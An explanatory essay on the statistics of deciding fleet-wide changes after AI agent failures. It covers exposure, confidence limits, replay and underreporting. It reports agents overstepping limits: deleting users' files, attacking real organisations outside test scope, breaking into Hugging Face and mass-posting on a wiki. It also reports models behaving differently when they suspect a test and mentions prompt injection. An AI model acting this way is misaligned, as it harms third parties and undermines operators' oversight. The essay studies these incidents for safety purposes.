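# How many observed failures should trigger fleet-wide changes to deployed AI agents

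## What is a fleet of agents, and what counts as a failure?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a browser, a command line or an email account, to act over many steps, whereas a chatbot only answers. Companies run the same agent for many people at once. The running copies that share a model, a set of tools or a set of safeguards make up a fleet. A fleet-wide change is one that the operator, the company running the fleet, applies to every copy at once. When a few copies fail, the operator has to decide whether to make such a change and how drastic it should be, usually before anyone knows how common the failure is. Drug regulators, antivirus makers and aviation authorities have long made similar decisions based on similarly few cases.

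OpenAI faced the problem after it released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026. The next day the AI investor Matt Shumer reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had deleted most of the files in a Mac's home directory (the folder that holds a user's own files) during a cleanup task. *Incident 1671* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, attributes the loss to a sub-agent that misread the variable storing that folder's location. On 16 July Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), that the company had investigated "a handful of reports". Most of the deletions occurred where users had given the agent full access, with no sandbox (a sealed-off area that limits what a program can touch) and no automatic review.

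Codex had more than five million weekly users at the start of June, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* that OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare, but OpenAI gave no rate.

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which is the number of tasks, runs or hours in which the failure could have occurred. Suppose the handful was five deletions and each of five million users ran one task. The rate is then one failure per million tasks. If only one user in a hundred had switched off the protections, the exposure falls to 50,000 tasks and the rate rises to one in 10,000. If the model tried to redefine the home directory in only one in a thousand of those tasks, the exposure is 50 and the rate is one in ten. Every figure except the five million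 is invented, but an operator in OpenAI's position would have to estimate all of them. Depending on the exposure used, the same five reports could mean that the failure is "extremely rare" or that it happens "one time in ten".

### Failures, reports and classes

A failure here means one occasion when an agent did something its operator did not permit, whether unprompted or because somebody tricked it. This definition is wider than some others. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) counts an event only if the agent's action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent rogue if it departs from its authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm. An operator has good reason to prefer the wider definition, because mistakenly wiping an empty folder is as useful for finding the cause as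 wiping a full one.

A report is a record that a failure may have happened. The number of reports can be higher or lower than the number of failures. Some failures produce no report, while the AI Incident Database lists four reports for a single failure, the loss of Shumer's files.

A failure class is a set of failures that share a cause, so one fix should prevent them all. Two failures can do similar damage and still belong to different classes. Notebookcheck described an AI programming assistant that erased an entire drive on a Windows machine while trying to remove temporary Python folders. The outcome resembles Shumer's, but the cause was a wrongly escaped quotation mark, so fixing how Codex handles the home directory would not have prevented it. Similarly, the AI Incident Database files a new case as a "variant" of an old one only if the causes, harms and AI system all match.

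### Why one copy's failure is evidence about the others

Copies of an agent have the same weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how a model responds. In the same situation, with the same tools and safeguards, they have the same chance of failing, and their behavior differs only because of randomness in how a model picks its next words. Patients on the same drug, by contrast, differ in genes, age and the other medicines they take, so a bad reaction may come from something peculiar to one patient. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that a single malicious prompt or unusual case can make all agents built on one base model fail at once, and that their agreement then looks like confirmation.

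Wang and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, measured how repeatable such failures are. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds a reported incident offline with made-up data and lets a current model act in it. It also runs the model in a control that lacks only the suspected hazard, such as a test suite wired to the live database. Running an agent again from the situation in which it failed is called a replay, and ROGUE-AI does this from reconstructed situations. The researchers repeated 15 of these replays at least 30 times each with one model, GPT-5.6-luna. The model did the harm in 28 to 30 of 30 runs in six situations, never in five, and in 12, 20, 21 and 27 of 30 runs in the other four. No harm occurred in 600 control runs.

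They also took 208 harmful sessions from five models, cut each one at the first harmful step, and had the same model redo that step five times. Only 14 were rare slips, which they defined as mistakes the model seldom repeated. Both results probably overstate how repeatable failures are in deployment, because harmful sessions come disproportionately from situations that nearly always go wrong, and the researchers built every situation around a known hazard. Over millions of ordinary tasks, slips that happen once in a hundred thousand runs could make up a much larger share of failures.

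A replay also doesn't measure how often the fleet meets the situation. Let *q* be the share of tasks that lead to the situation and *p* the chance that a copy in that situation fails. Failures from this cause then occur in *q* × *p* of all tasks. Copies with the same tools and safeguards share *p*, and a few dozen replays give a rough value for it. The value of *q* depends on what people ask their agents to do and what they let the agents access, and a single failure shows only that *q* is above zero. In the invented figures above, *p* was one in ten and *q* was one in 100,000.

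Permissions also limit the inference. A sandboxed copy of Codex had the same weights as Shumer's in July, and presumably the same tendency to confuse the two directories, but the sandbox would have kept that mistake from reaching the user's files. Wang and colleagues found that differences between the rebuilt situations explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between models explained 2%. They also ran ten of the situations in the shipped products Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. In one situation, the files on disk were empty stand-ins for originals stored in the cloud, and each product destroyed files in all three attempts. Neither product did any harm in the other nine.

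If the choice of model matters as little as that 2% suggests, a weakness can extend well beyond one company's fleet. The five models, from four companies, all caused harm in 18 of the 108 rebuilt incidents. None did in 51, and some but not all did in the other 39. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially when they are large or come from the same company. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which tested agents in simulated financial markets, found no such company effect. In its tests, two strong models from different companies erred together more than two weak ones from the same company. Both papers agree that more capable models fail in more similar ways, so switching to a rival's best model may not eliminate the failure.

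Safeguards built from the same model have the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a model checking code will tend to overlook the same flaws it tends to overlook when writing code. The sub-agent that reportedly deleted Shumer's files was a reviewer.

### What an operator can change

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists steps open to an AI provider after an incident, among them restricting what agents can do, revoking access, and going back to a model checkpoint known to be safe. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a classification of real responses, puts the withdrawal of a whole system in the same category as the reminders to take breaks that OpenAI added to ChatGPT. For a decision about a fleet those need to be far apart. Ordered by how much legitimate work they interrupt, the options are roughly these:

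1. Watch for a pattern. The operator adds a monitoring rule that flags a suspicious sequence of actions, and no task stops. The price is computing and the time of whoever reads the alerts. In return the operator starts to learn the exposure.

2. Block a pattern. Every copy halts when its next action matches the rule. By 20 August OpenAI had taken a narrow step of this kind, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026): Codex now checks the target of a deletion before carrying it out. Broad rules do worse. Felicia and colleagues tested a guardrail with 847 pattern rules that caught 86% of the runs that went wrong, but over three-quarters of its alerts came on harmless steps, before any violation. In a monitor that is a nuisance. In a block it stops work that was going fine.

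3. Withdraw a tool or permission, or make the agent wait for a person's approval before using it. When Wang and colleagues had a simulated user confirm actions, none of their five models did any harm. GPT-5.6-luna then finished only 7 of 27 tasks, against 94 of 234 without a defence, though the other four models finished a larger share than before (the two sets of tasks were not the same).

4. Return to an earlier version. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) explains why this takes more than restoring an old prompt. The earlier version needs the tools and settings it used to run with, it may be unable to read memory that the newer one wrote, and some of what the newer one did in outside systems is past undoing. Old mistakes can come back as well. Of the 51 rebuilt incidents that current models avoided, older or weaker models repeated 23 without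 any change to the set-up.

5. Suspend the service. All legitimate work stops, including that of users who were never exposed.

The order holds only for changes of similar breadth, since removing one seldom-used permission may be less disruptive than a crude block on all deletions. OpenAI's first response in July was near the less disruptive end. The Decoder reported that the company was revising its developer documentation, steering users toward safer permission modes and adding safeguards.

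### Accidents, attacks and demonstrations

Some failures are caused by attackers. The most common technique is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page, email or document and the agent follows it as an instruction. An attack class is a failure class caused by a technique that an attacker can vary and repeat. Accidents recur about as often as ordinary work runs into the hazard, so last month's rate is a fair guide to next month's. Past rates are less reliable for attacks, because the attacker chooses how often to attack and can change the technique once it is blocked.

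Harm that has happened also differs from a demonstrated weakness. The OECD's incident monitor similarly distinguishes incidents, where harm has occurred, from hazards, where it could occur. Its entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes an incident. When a researcher deliberately makes a shipped product fail, the demonstration can establish the cause more firmly than a user's complaint does, but it does not help estimate how often the product fails, because the researcher set out to produce the failure.

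Wang and colleagues also compiled a catalogue of incidents that shows roughly how much evidence of each sort exists. They collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and checked each against the most detailed source they could open. They corrected 76 of the records and excluded two that conflicted with their sources. One was a story about an agent deleting a finished season of Swedish television, which the broadcaster's own investigation attributed to human error. After further exclusions, such as cases where the vendor's own infrastructure was at fault, 199 incidents remained.

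Of these, 72 caused harm in real use, and 62 of the 72 had no attacker. Another 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, and all but one involved an adversary. The remaining 38 came from vendors' own evaluations and from threat reports. Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrations but only 2 of the 72 harms in real use. Attackers may not have bothered yet, the defences may mostly hold, or victims may seldom notice an injection and publish it. Public reports are not enough to tell which. The usual failure in real use is closer to Shumer's. The most common cause was an action on the wrong target (23 of 72), and the most common harm was lost data (32).

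The number of eligible incidents rose from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026, and those without an attacker rose from 13 to 77. Since nobody published how much the agents were used, the increase could reflect worse agents, more agents or more attentive reporters. Entries also differ in how many agents they cover. One entry, the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, covers some 700.

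The 199 incidents are few once they are divided by kind of failure. Wang and colleagues sorted them by setting (coding, browsing, payments and so on) and by root cause, which gave 38 classes. The largest class has 27 incidents, and 14 classes have exactly one. These classes are broader than failure classes as defined here. The 21 incidents in which a coding agent acted on the wrong target are very unlikely to all have the same remedy, so a stricter sorting would produce more classes, including more with a single incident. The sorting is also uncertain, because a model that relabelled the 72 incidents in the wild without seeing the first labels chose the same root cause for 55 of them.

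## What can a handful of failures show about the failure rate?

An operator facing a new failure often has only one incident to learn from. Counts this small leave the failure rate very uncertain, but they do rule out some rates. The operator can work out which ones with simple arithmetic, starting with the case of no failures.

### No failures yet

Suppose that each task fails with the same chance *r*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* tasks all succeed is then (1 − *r*)^*n*. For an operator who has seen no failures in *n* tasks, the conventional upper limit on *r* is the value at which that record would have a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) ≈ −3.00. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is very close to −*r*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

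Under the rule of three, an agent that completes *n* tasks without a failure has a failure rate below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the method, which sets the limit too low at most one time in twenty. Wang and colleagues saw no harm in 600 control runs, so if the runs were independent, the rate of harm in such controls is below 0.5% with 95% confidence.

The upper limit on the failure rate falls slowly as a developer runs more tests without a failure. A developer that tests an agent on 10,000 tasks before release and sees no failures has shown only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. If the true rate is one in a million, a test of that size will have no failures 99 times in 100, but a fleet that runs a million tasks a day will fail about once a day.

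### One, three or four failures

Once failures appear, the operator needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. When many tasks each have a small chance of failing, the number of failures follows the Poisson distribution. If the expected number is λ (the rate times the number of tasks), the chance of seeing exactly *k* failures is e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!. The exact 95% interval for λ runs from the value at which *k* or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time to the value at which *k* or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For a single failure, solving 1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025 gives a lower limit of 0.03, and solving e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025 gives an upper limit of 5.6.

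| Failures seen | 95% interval for the expected number | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 14 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 9 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 4 |

One failure in a million tasks is compatible with any rate between one in 40 million and one in 180,000. The next two failures narrow the range a lot, and each later one narrows it less.

These limits assume that the operator chose the stretch of tasks without knowing how many failures it contained. Often, though, a failure prompts the count. If the operator counts tasks from launch up to the first failure, the record is certain to contain one failure, and dividing one by the number of tasks tends to overstate the rate. The upper limit is then 3.7 instead of 5.6.

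### Adding what the operator already knew

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes its review of 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic's Claude models could have reached the internet. In three incidents, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. That is a rate of about one in 47,000, with Poisson limits of one in 228,000 and one in 16,000.

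That calculation leaves out what Anthropic's staff believed before July. Bayesian statistics represents earlier beliefs as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates, and updates it with the data. The gamma distribution is a convenient prior for failure rates because its two parameters, *a* and *b*, work like earlier experience of *a* failures in *b* tasks. Its density at a failure rate of *r* is proportional to *r*^(*a* − 1) × e^(−*br*). At that rate, the chance of seeing *k* failures in *n* tasks is proportional to *r*^*k* × e^(−*nr*). Multiplying the two gives another gamma distribution, with parameters *a* + *k* and *b* + *n* and an average rate of (*a* + *k*)/(*b* + *n*).

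Suppose an analyst expected one such incident in a million runs and trusted that figure as much as if it had come from a million runs (*a* = 1, *b* = 1,000,000). After the three incidents, the analyst's estimate is 4/1,141,006, or one in 285,000. A colleague with the same expectation but a tenth of the confidence (*a* = 0.1, *b* = 100,000) gets 3.1/241,006, or one in 78,000. Their estimates differ by a factor of nearly four, although both expected the same rate and saw the same data.

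After only a few failures, the prior can matter as much as the data, so an operator should check that the two are compatible. Under the confident analyst's prior, the chance of three or more incidents in 141,006 runs was about one in 530. After such an unlikely result, it makes more sense to doubt the prior than to average it with the data, since a new model or tool may have made the old experience irrelevant. An operator with no useful experience can set *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and a record with no incidents then gives the rule of three again.

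### The choice of exposure

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that contained them. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

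| Exposure | Size | Incidents | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs reviewed in July | 141,006 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000 |
| Transcripts with signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million | 1 in 8.4 million to 1 in 900,000 |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million | 1 in 441 million to 1 in 47 million |

The highest of these rates is about 2,500 times the lowest, and none of the intervals overlap. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the number of failures, but not for a poor choice of exposure.

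Anthropic could use the 481 million to estimate how often its models do this across all their internal work. The 141,006 would be better for predicting the next round of cybersecurity tests. Neither is much use for judging how Claude behaves when it has the opportunity, because nearly all of those runs offered none. In all four incidents, a configuration error had left a supposedly sealed test open to the internet, and in three, the model had first failed to reach or beat its assigned target. The most useful figure would be the number of runs in that position, which Anthropic doesn't give.

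The rule of three does apply to the wider search, which found no new incidents in some 481 million transcripts. Apart from the known cases, the rate should therefore be below one in 160 million, provided that the search would have caught any incident that occurred. The evidence that the search was this reliable is that it caught the four incidents Anthropic already knew about. But a search that finds only 47% of such incidents still has a 5% chance of catching all four. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search, which made them easier to catch.

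### Seven runs in four incidents

The four incidents took place in seven runs. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs of one test, and each of the other three incidents happened in a single run. The seven failures weren't independent, because the four Opus runs had the same model, prompt and target, so if one went wrong, the others were likely to go wrong too. They therefore don't justify using the Poisson limits for seven failures, 2.8 and 14.4, which are proportionally tighter than the limits for four.

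A common correction is to square the total number of failures and divide by the sum of the squared cluster sizes. Here that is 49/(16 + 1 + 1 + 1), or about 2.6, so the seven runs provide less evidence about the failure rate than three independent failures would. The figure is lower even than the number of incidents, four, because the next incident could involve one run or four.

Even a count of 2.6 failures may be too high. An outside company, Irregular, built all the tests involved, and Anthropic blamed the open internet access in the July cases on a misunderstanding between the two firms. If the decision is about how to set up tests, that misunderstanding may be the only failure, and a count of one has an interval from 0.03 to 5.6. For a decision about the models, however, the misunderstanding only created the opportunity, and four different Claude models took it. That is fairly good evidence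 that the fault isn't limited to one version.

### Nine runs out of 43

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran a test in which agents had the opportunity to take unsanctioned actions in every run. It gave them a cybersecurity challenge, deliberately left internet access open, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). The Poisson distribution is a poor approximation at such a high rate, but the exact binomial interval, which follows the same logic, runs from 10% to 36%.

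AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted beyond its task in one of 35 runs, which gives a confidence interval for its rate of 0.1% to 15%. Five other models did so in none of their 44 runs, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 7% on their combined rate.

AISI's figure for Mythos 5 is about 10,000 times the rate in Anthropic's July search. Part of the gap may come from the model, since the July figure also covers other models, but most of it probably comes from how often the agents faced the dangerous situation. Anthropic's search measured *q* × *p*, where *q* is the share of tasks that lead to that situation and *p* is the chance of failing in it. AISI put every run in much the same situation, so it came close to measuring *p* alone.

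The interval from 10% to 36% is still too narrow, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. AISI traced most of the 19 actions it catalogued to a sustained effort by one agent. If that agent had not misbehaved, some of the other runs might have had no failures.

AISI had also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. If none of them showed it, the rate across AISI's past tests would be below one in 13,000. That would be reassuring about older models but would provide almost no evidence about Mythos 5.

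### Turning one failure into a rate

Few operators would run 43 copies of an agent on the internet just to measure *p*. Replay is a more practical method, and Anthropic tried two versions of it on its incidents.

In the simpler version, researchers cut a saved transcript at a chosen point and let the model continue from there many times. They tried this on a good outcome from one of the July incidents, in which the internal research model had realised that its target was a real company and stopped by itself. Anthropic had counted this among its reasons for cautious optimism. When researchers replayed the run from that moment, allowing up to ten more actions each time, the model stopped in only 5.5% of attempts. The one observed success was a poor guide to how often the model would stop, just as one observed failure would be a poor guide to the failure rate. The model might still have stopped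 later. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 200 actions 68% of the time. If its decisions are strongly correlated, it might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Researchers can also look for the cause of a failure by editing the transcript before they replay it. Claude Opus 4.7 engaged the real company's system in about 69% of unedited replays. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference (67%), but a banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition in the instructions cut it to zero. The model seems to have known that its target was real and wrongly assumed that it had permission. The position of a reminder can also affect how well it works, which matters to an operator planning to fix a fleet by adding one line to its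 instructions. With Mythos 5, a reminder of the task's scope stopped the harmful behaviour 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

Anthropic's more elaborate version recreated the whole situation. A second AI model simulated the surrounding network and gave the tested model a hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. With 150 runs, sampling error is only about six to eight percentage points either way.

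The larger doubts are about the simulation. The model that plays the network tries to provoke bad behaviour, so Anthropic expects these rates to be higher than a fixed environment would produce. Anthropic also doesn't know how often such conditions arise in ordinary use, so *q* is as uncertain as before.

In every harmful run, the model's written reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the reasoning treated everything as a simulation. In the rest, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. Since the situation was a simulation, one could argue that these runs show little about behaviour in the real world.

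The original incident weakens that argument, because Mythos 5 reasoned the same way when it was on the real internet. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) weaken it further in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They built their own simulations of the AISI incident, in which Mythos 5 often attacked even where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is good advice for fleet operators, since a copy that wrongly believes it is in a simulation does just as much damage.

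A model can also behave better because it suspects it is being tested, which lowers the measured failure rate. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the worst of the models they tested, but disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they were aware of the test. The 82% may therefore be too high and the figures near 30% too low, and a replay can't easily show whether they are.

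Once someone has built a replay, others can run it on models that have not failed yet. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes such a test, run before GPT-6 Astra's release. The model carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

Replay has to start from a known or suspected failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to predict failures that no test had yet produced, by measuring how close the model came to failing. For each query in a test set, they measured *p*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Even when every answer in the test is acceptable, *p* can be one in a thousand for some queries and one in a billion for others.

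Their method then has three steps:

1. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of its rarity. The highest score among 1,000 queries stands for roughly a one-in-1,000 query. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use for record floods, implies that under fairly general conditions these points lie close to a straight line.
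3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score found there back into a *p*.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a *p* of 10^(−4) and the worst in 1,000 has a *p* of 10^(−3), so the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3. A straight line on this plot means the exponent shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, to 2.25 for the worst in 10,000 and 1.69 for the worst in 100,000. The model would then fail on the worst of 100,000 queries about 2% of the time, twenty times as often as on the worst query in the test.

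Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries seeking dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The researchers never forecast for deployments more than a thousand times the size of the test, and they always drew test and deployment queries from the same source.

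Later work has supported the method in part. Jones and colleagues had mostly used convenient stand-ins for *p*, such as the probability of one specific harmful sentence. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of any harmful answer in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered a model's internal activity to make such answers common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. This took ten to twenty times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly, and 500 were enough to estimate a chance of about one in 10,000. Extreme-value forecasts based on these estimates accurately predicted average and worst-case harm on held-out queries. The researchers also found that an innocent rewording of a query could change its *p* by several orders of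 magnitude.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) got a worse result in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. On real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest chance that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They point out that the forecast assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the test and that the test contains the kinds of task that will score highest in deployment. They propose retraining the model so that its scores follow the line. This cut the squared forecasting error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, a password game and a toy maze with rare traps.

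Fleets of agents are likely to violate the assumption about what the test contains. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. It now does. Near misses in solvable exercises might have shown little about what the models would do in an unsolvable one. The three papers also do not cover agents that use real tools over many steps, for which each sample used to measure *p* on one task can take hours of computing.

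### How many clean tasks show that a fix worked?

After a fix, the operator goes back to counting tasks without failures. By the rule of three, the operator needs about three million such tasks to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. One failure during the count raises the requirement to 4.7 million tasks, and two raise it to 6.3 million.

If each of Codex's five million weekly users ran one task a week, the fleet would complete three million tasks in a little over four days. But this tests the fix on users. If the fix did nothing and the true rate is ten in a million, about 30 of their tasks will fail. The tasks also have to resemble the ones from before the fix. If news of deleted files has made people less willing to give the agent full access, failures will drop whether or not the fix works.

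An operator who knows which situation caused a failure can test a fix in far fewer runs by replaying that situation. Suppose the situation comes up in one task in 100,000 (*q*) and the agent fails in one in ten of those tasks (*p*), for an overall failure rate of one in a million. Showing that a fix has cut this rate at least tenfold would take 30 million ordinary tasks without a failure, but only 300 replays without one, because those replays would put *p* below 1%. The replay result depends on the estimate of *q*. If the situation actually comes up in one task in 10,000, the same 300 replays show only that the overall rate is below one in a million.

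OpenAI used replay in this way after it paused an internal model built for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI added new safeguards and replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI also warns that a replay may not reproduce the original action, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction.

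A clean replay is therefore weak evidence unless the operator has measured how often the unrepaired agent fails in the same set-up. If it failed 82% of the time, two clean replays are enough, since an unrepaired agent would pass both only 3% of the time. If it failed 5% of the time, the operator needs 59 clean replays. Replays of one situation also can't show whether the fix has caused new failures elsewhere, so the operator still has to monitor ordinary tasks, where it usually sees only the failures that somebody reports. If users report one failure in ten, the operator needs 30 million tasks without a reported failure, rather than three million.

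## Why does the number of reports differ from the number of failures?

The reporting fraction is the share of failures that reach the people who decide on fleet-wide changes. The one in ten assumed above was an example, and nobody seems to have published a measured figure for AI agents. Researchers have measured it many times in medicine, where drug regulators rely on doctors, pharmacists and patients to report suspected side effects.

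### Failures that nobody reports

A 2006 systematic review by Hazell and Shakir compared reported drug reactions with those found by closer monitoring in hospitals and general practices. About 94% went unreported, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. A more recent paper, *Hospital Pharmacists’ Perspectives on Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting*, puts the figure at up to 95%. If 94% of agent failures also went unreported, there would be about 17 failures for every report. Three reports would then suggest about 50 failures, and scaling the 95% confidence limits for a count of three (0.6 and 8.8) in the same way would give limits of about 10 and 150.

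The fraction reported varies widely, however, even for severe reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% led to a report. At one Australian centre, 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. Five reports would mean 125 failures at the Canadian rate and about seven at the Australian one. An operator therefore can't borrow a rate from medicine and has to measure its own.

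Some failures go unreported because nobody noticed them. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* describes a survey of 132 health professionals, 38% of whom had not always reported the reactions they suspected. But 43 of the 55 who had never reported a reaction said they would have if they had ever suspected one. Similarly, when Anthropic told three organisations in July that its models had broken into their systems, two said they had not detected the break-ins, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

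A user will notice if their home directory disappears, but a company may not notice that an agent has copied its data. Data loss was the most common harm in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, perhaps partly because it is hard to overlook. An operator that ranks failure classes by number of reports will tend to fix the most noticeable ones first.

Reports also arrive late. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI's disclosure page described 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. The company added four that week, all from June, and had learned of three of them only in August or September. The most recent months will therefore nearly always look better than they were, and an operator that has just shipped a fix may mistake the delay in reports for evidence that the fix worked.

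### One failure, several reports

Duplicate reports inflate the count. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 public channels, including vulnerability advisories, vendors' disclosures, court records and the press, and collected 602 candidate records of agent-related events disclosed since 2022. They looked for duplicates by comparing identifiers, quotations, dates and titles, and a person checked every proposed match. They merged 115 duplicates, nearly one in five of the candidates, which left 487 records.

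Famous failures produce more reports. The OECD's monitor, which groups news stories into incidents, has at least three entries that include the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) dates from 21 July, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) from 31 July, and *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) from September. The AI Incident Database files the articles and company statements about the attack under a single incident number.

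Merging reports can also undercount failures. Two users who lose their home directories in the same week will write very similar reports, and an operator that merges them will count one failure instead of two.

The count also depends on what is treated as one failure. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German programming wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Kumar and colleagues record a whole campaign once, however many posts or victims it involves, while someone counting every unauthorised action would get about 17,000. Like the four Opus runs, the posts aren't independent, so the higher count greatly overstates the evidence about the failure rate. But a count of one doesn't reflect how much cleaning up the wiki's owner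 had to do.

### Harder searches find more

In September 2026 the number of incidents at OpenAI seemed to grow about a thousandfold in under two weeks. In the middle of the month the company had found roughly two dozen, according to a person briefed on the matter (Reuters, cited in Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). On 26 September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that tens of thousands were under investigation. The same day, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026) that the true number wasn't the "dozens" OpenAI had spoken of.

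However, the two figures count different things. Other figures from the same weeks also differ in what they count, including those in Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) and TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | About 24 | Incidents of undesirable agent behaviour that OpenAI had found | Mills |
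| 16 September | 6 | Incidents that OpenAI published that day | Fried and Sabin |
| 25 September | 53 | Times that agents posted a ChatGPT user's image online | Mills |
| 26 September | Tens of thousands | Episodes under review by OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers | Mills |
| 26 September | Over 100 | Organisations that OpenAI had notified | TechSpot |
| 16 October | 19 | Incidents described on OpenAI's disclosure page | Forlini |

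The tens of thousands of reports include failed attempts as well as successful ones, and some come from tests in which developers tried to provoke misbehaviour. Most have no known victim. The number of organisations notified also differs from the number of break-ins, because OpenAI sends notices even when it can't tell whether the information an agent took was meant to be public.

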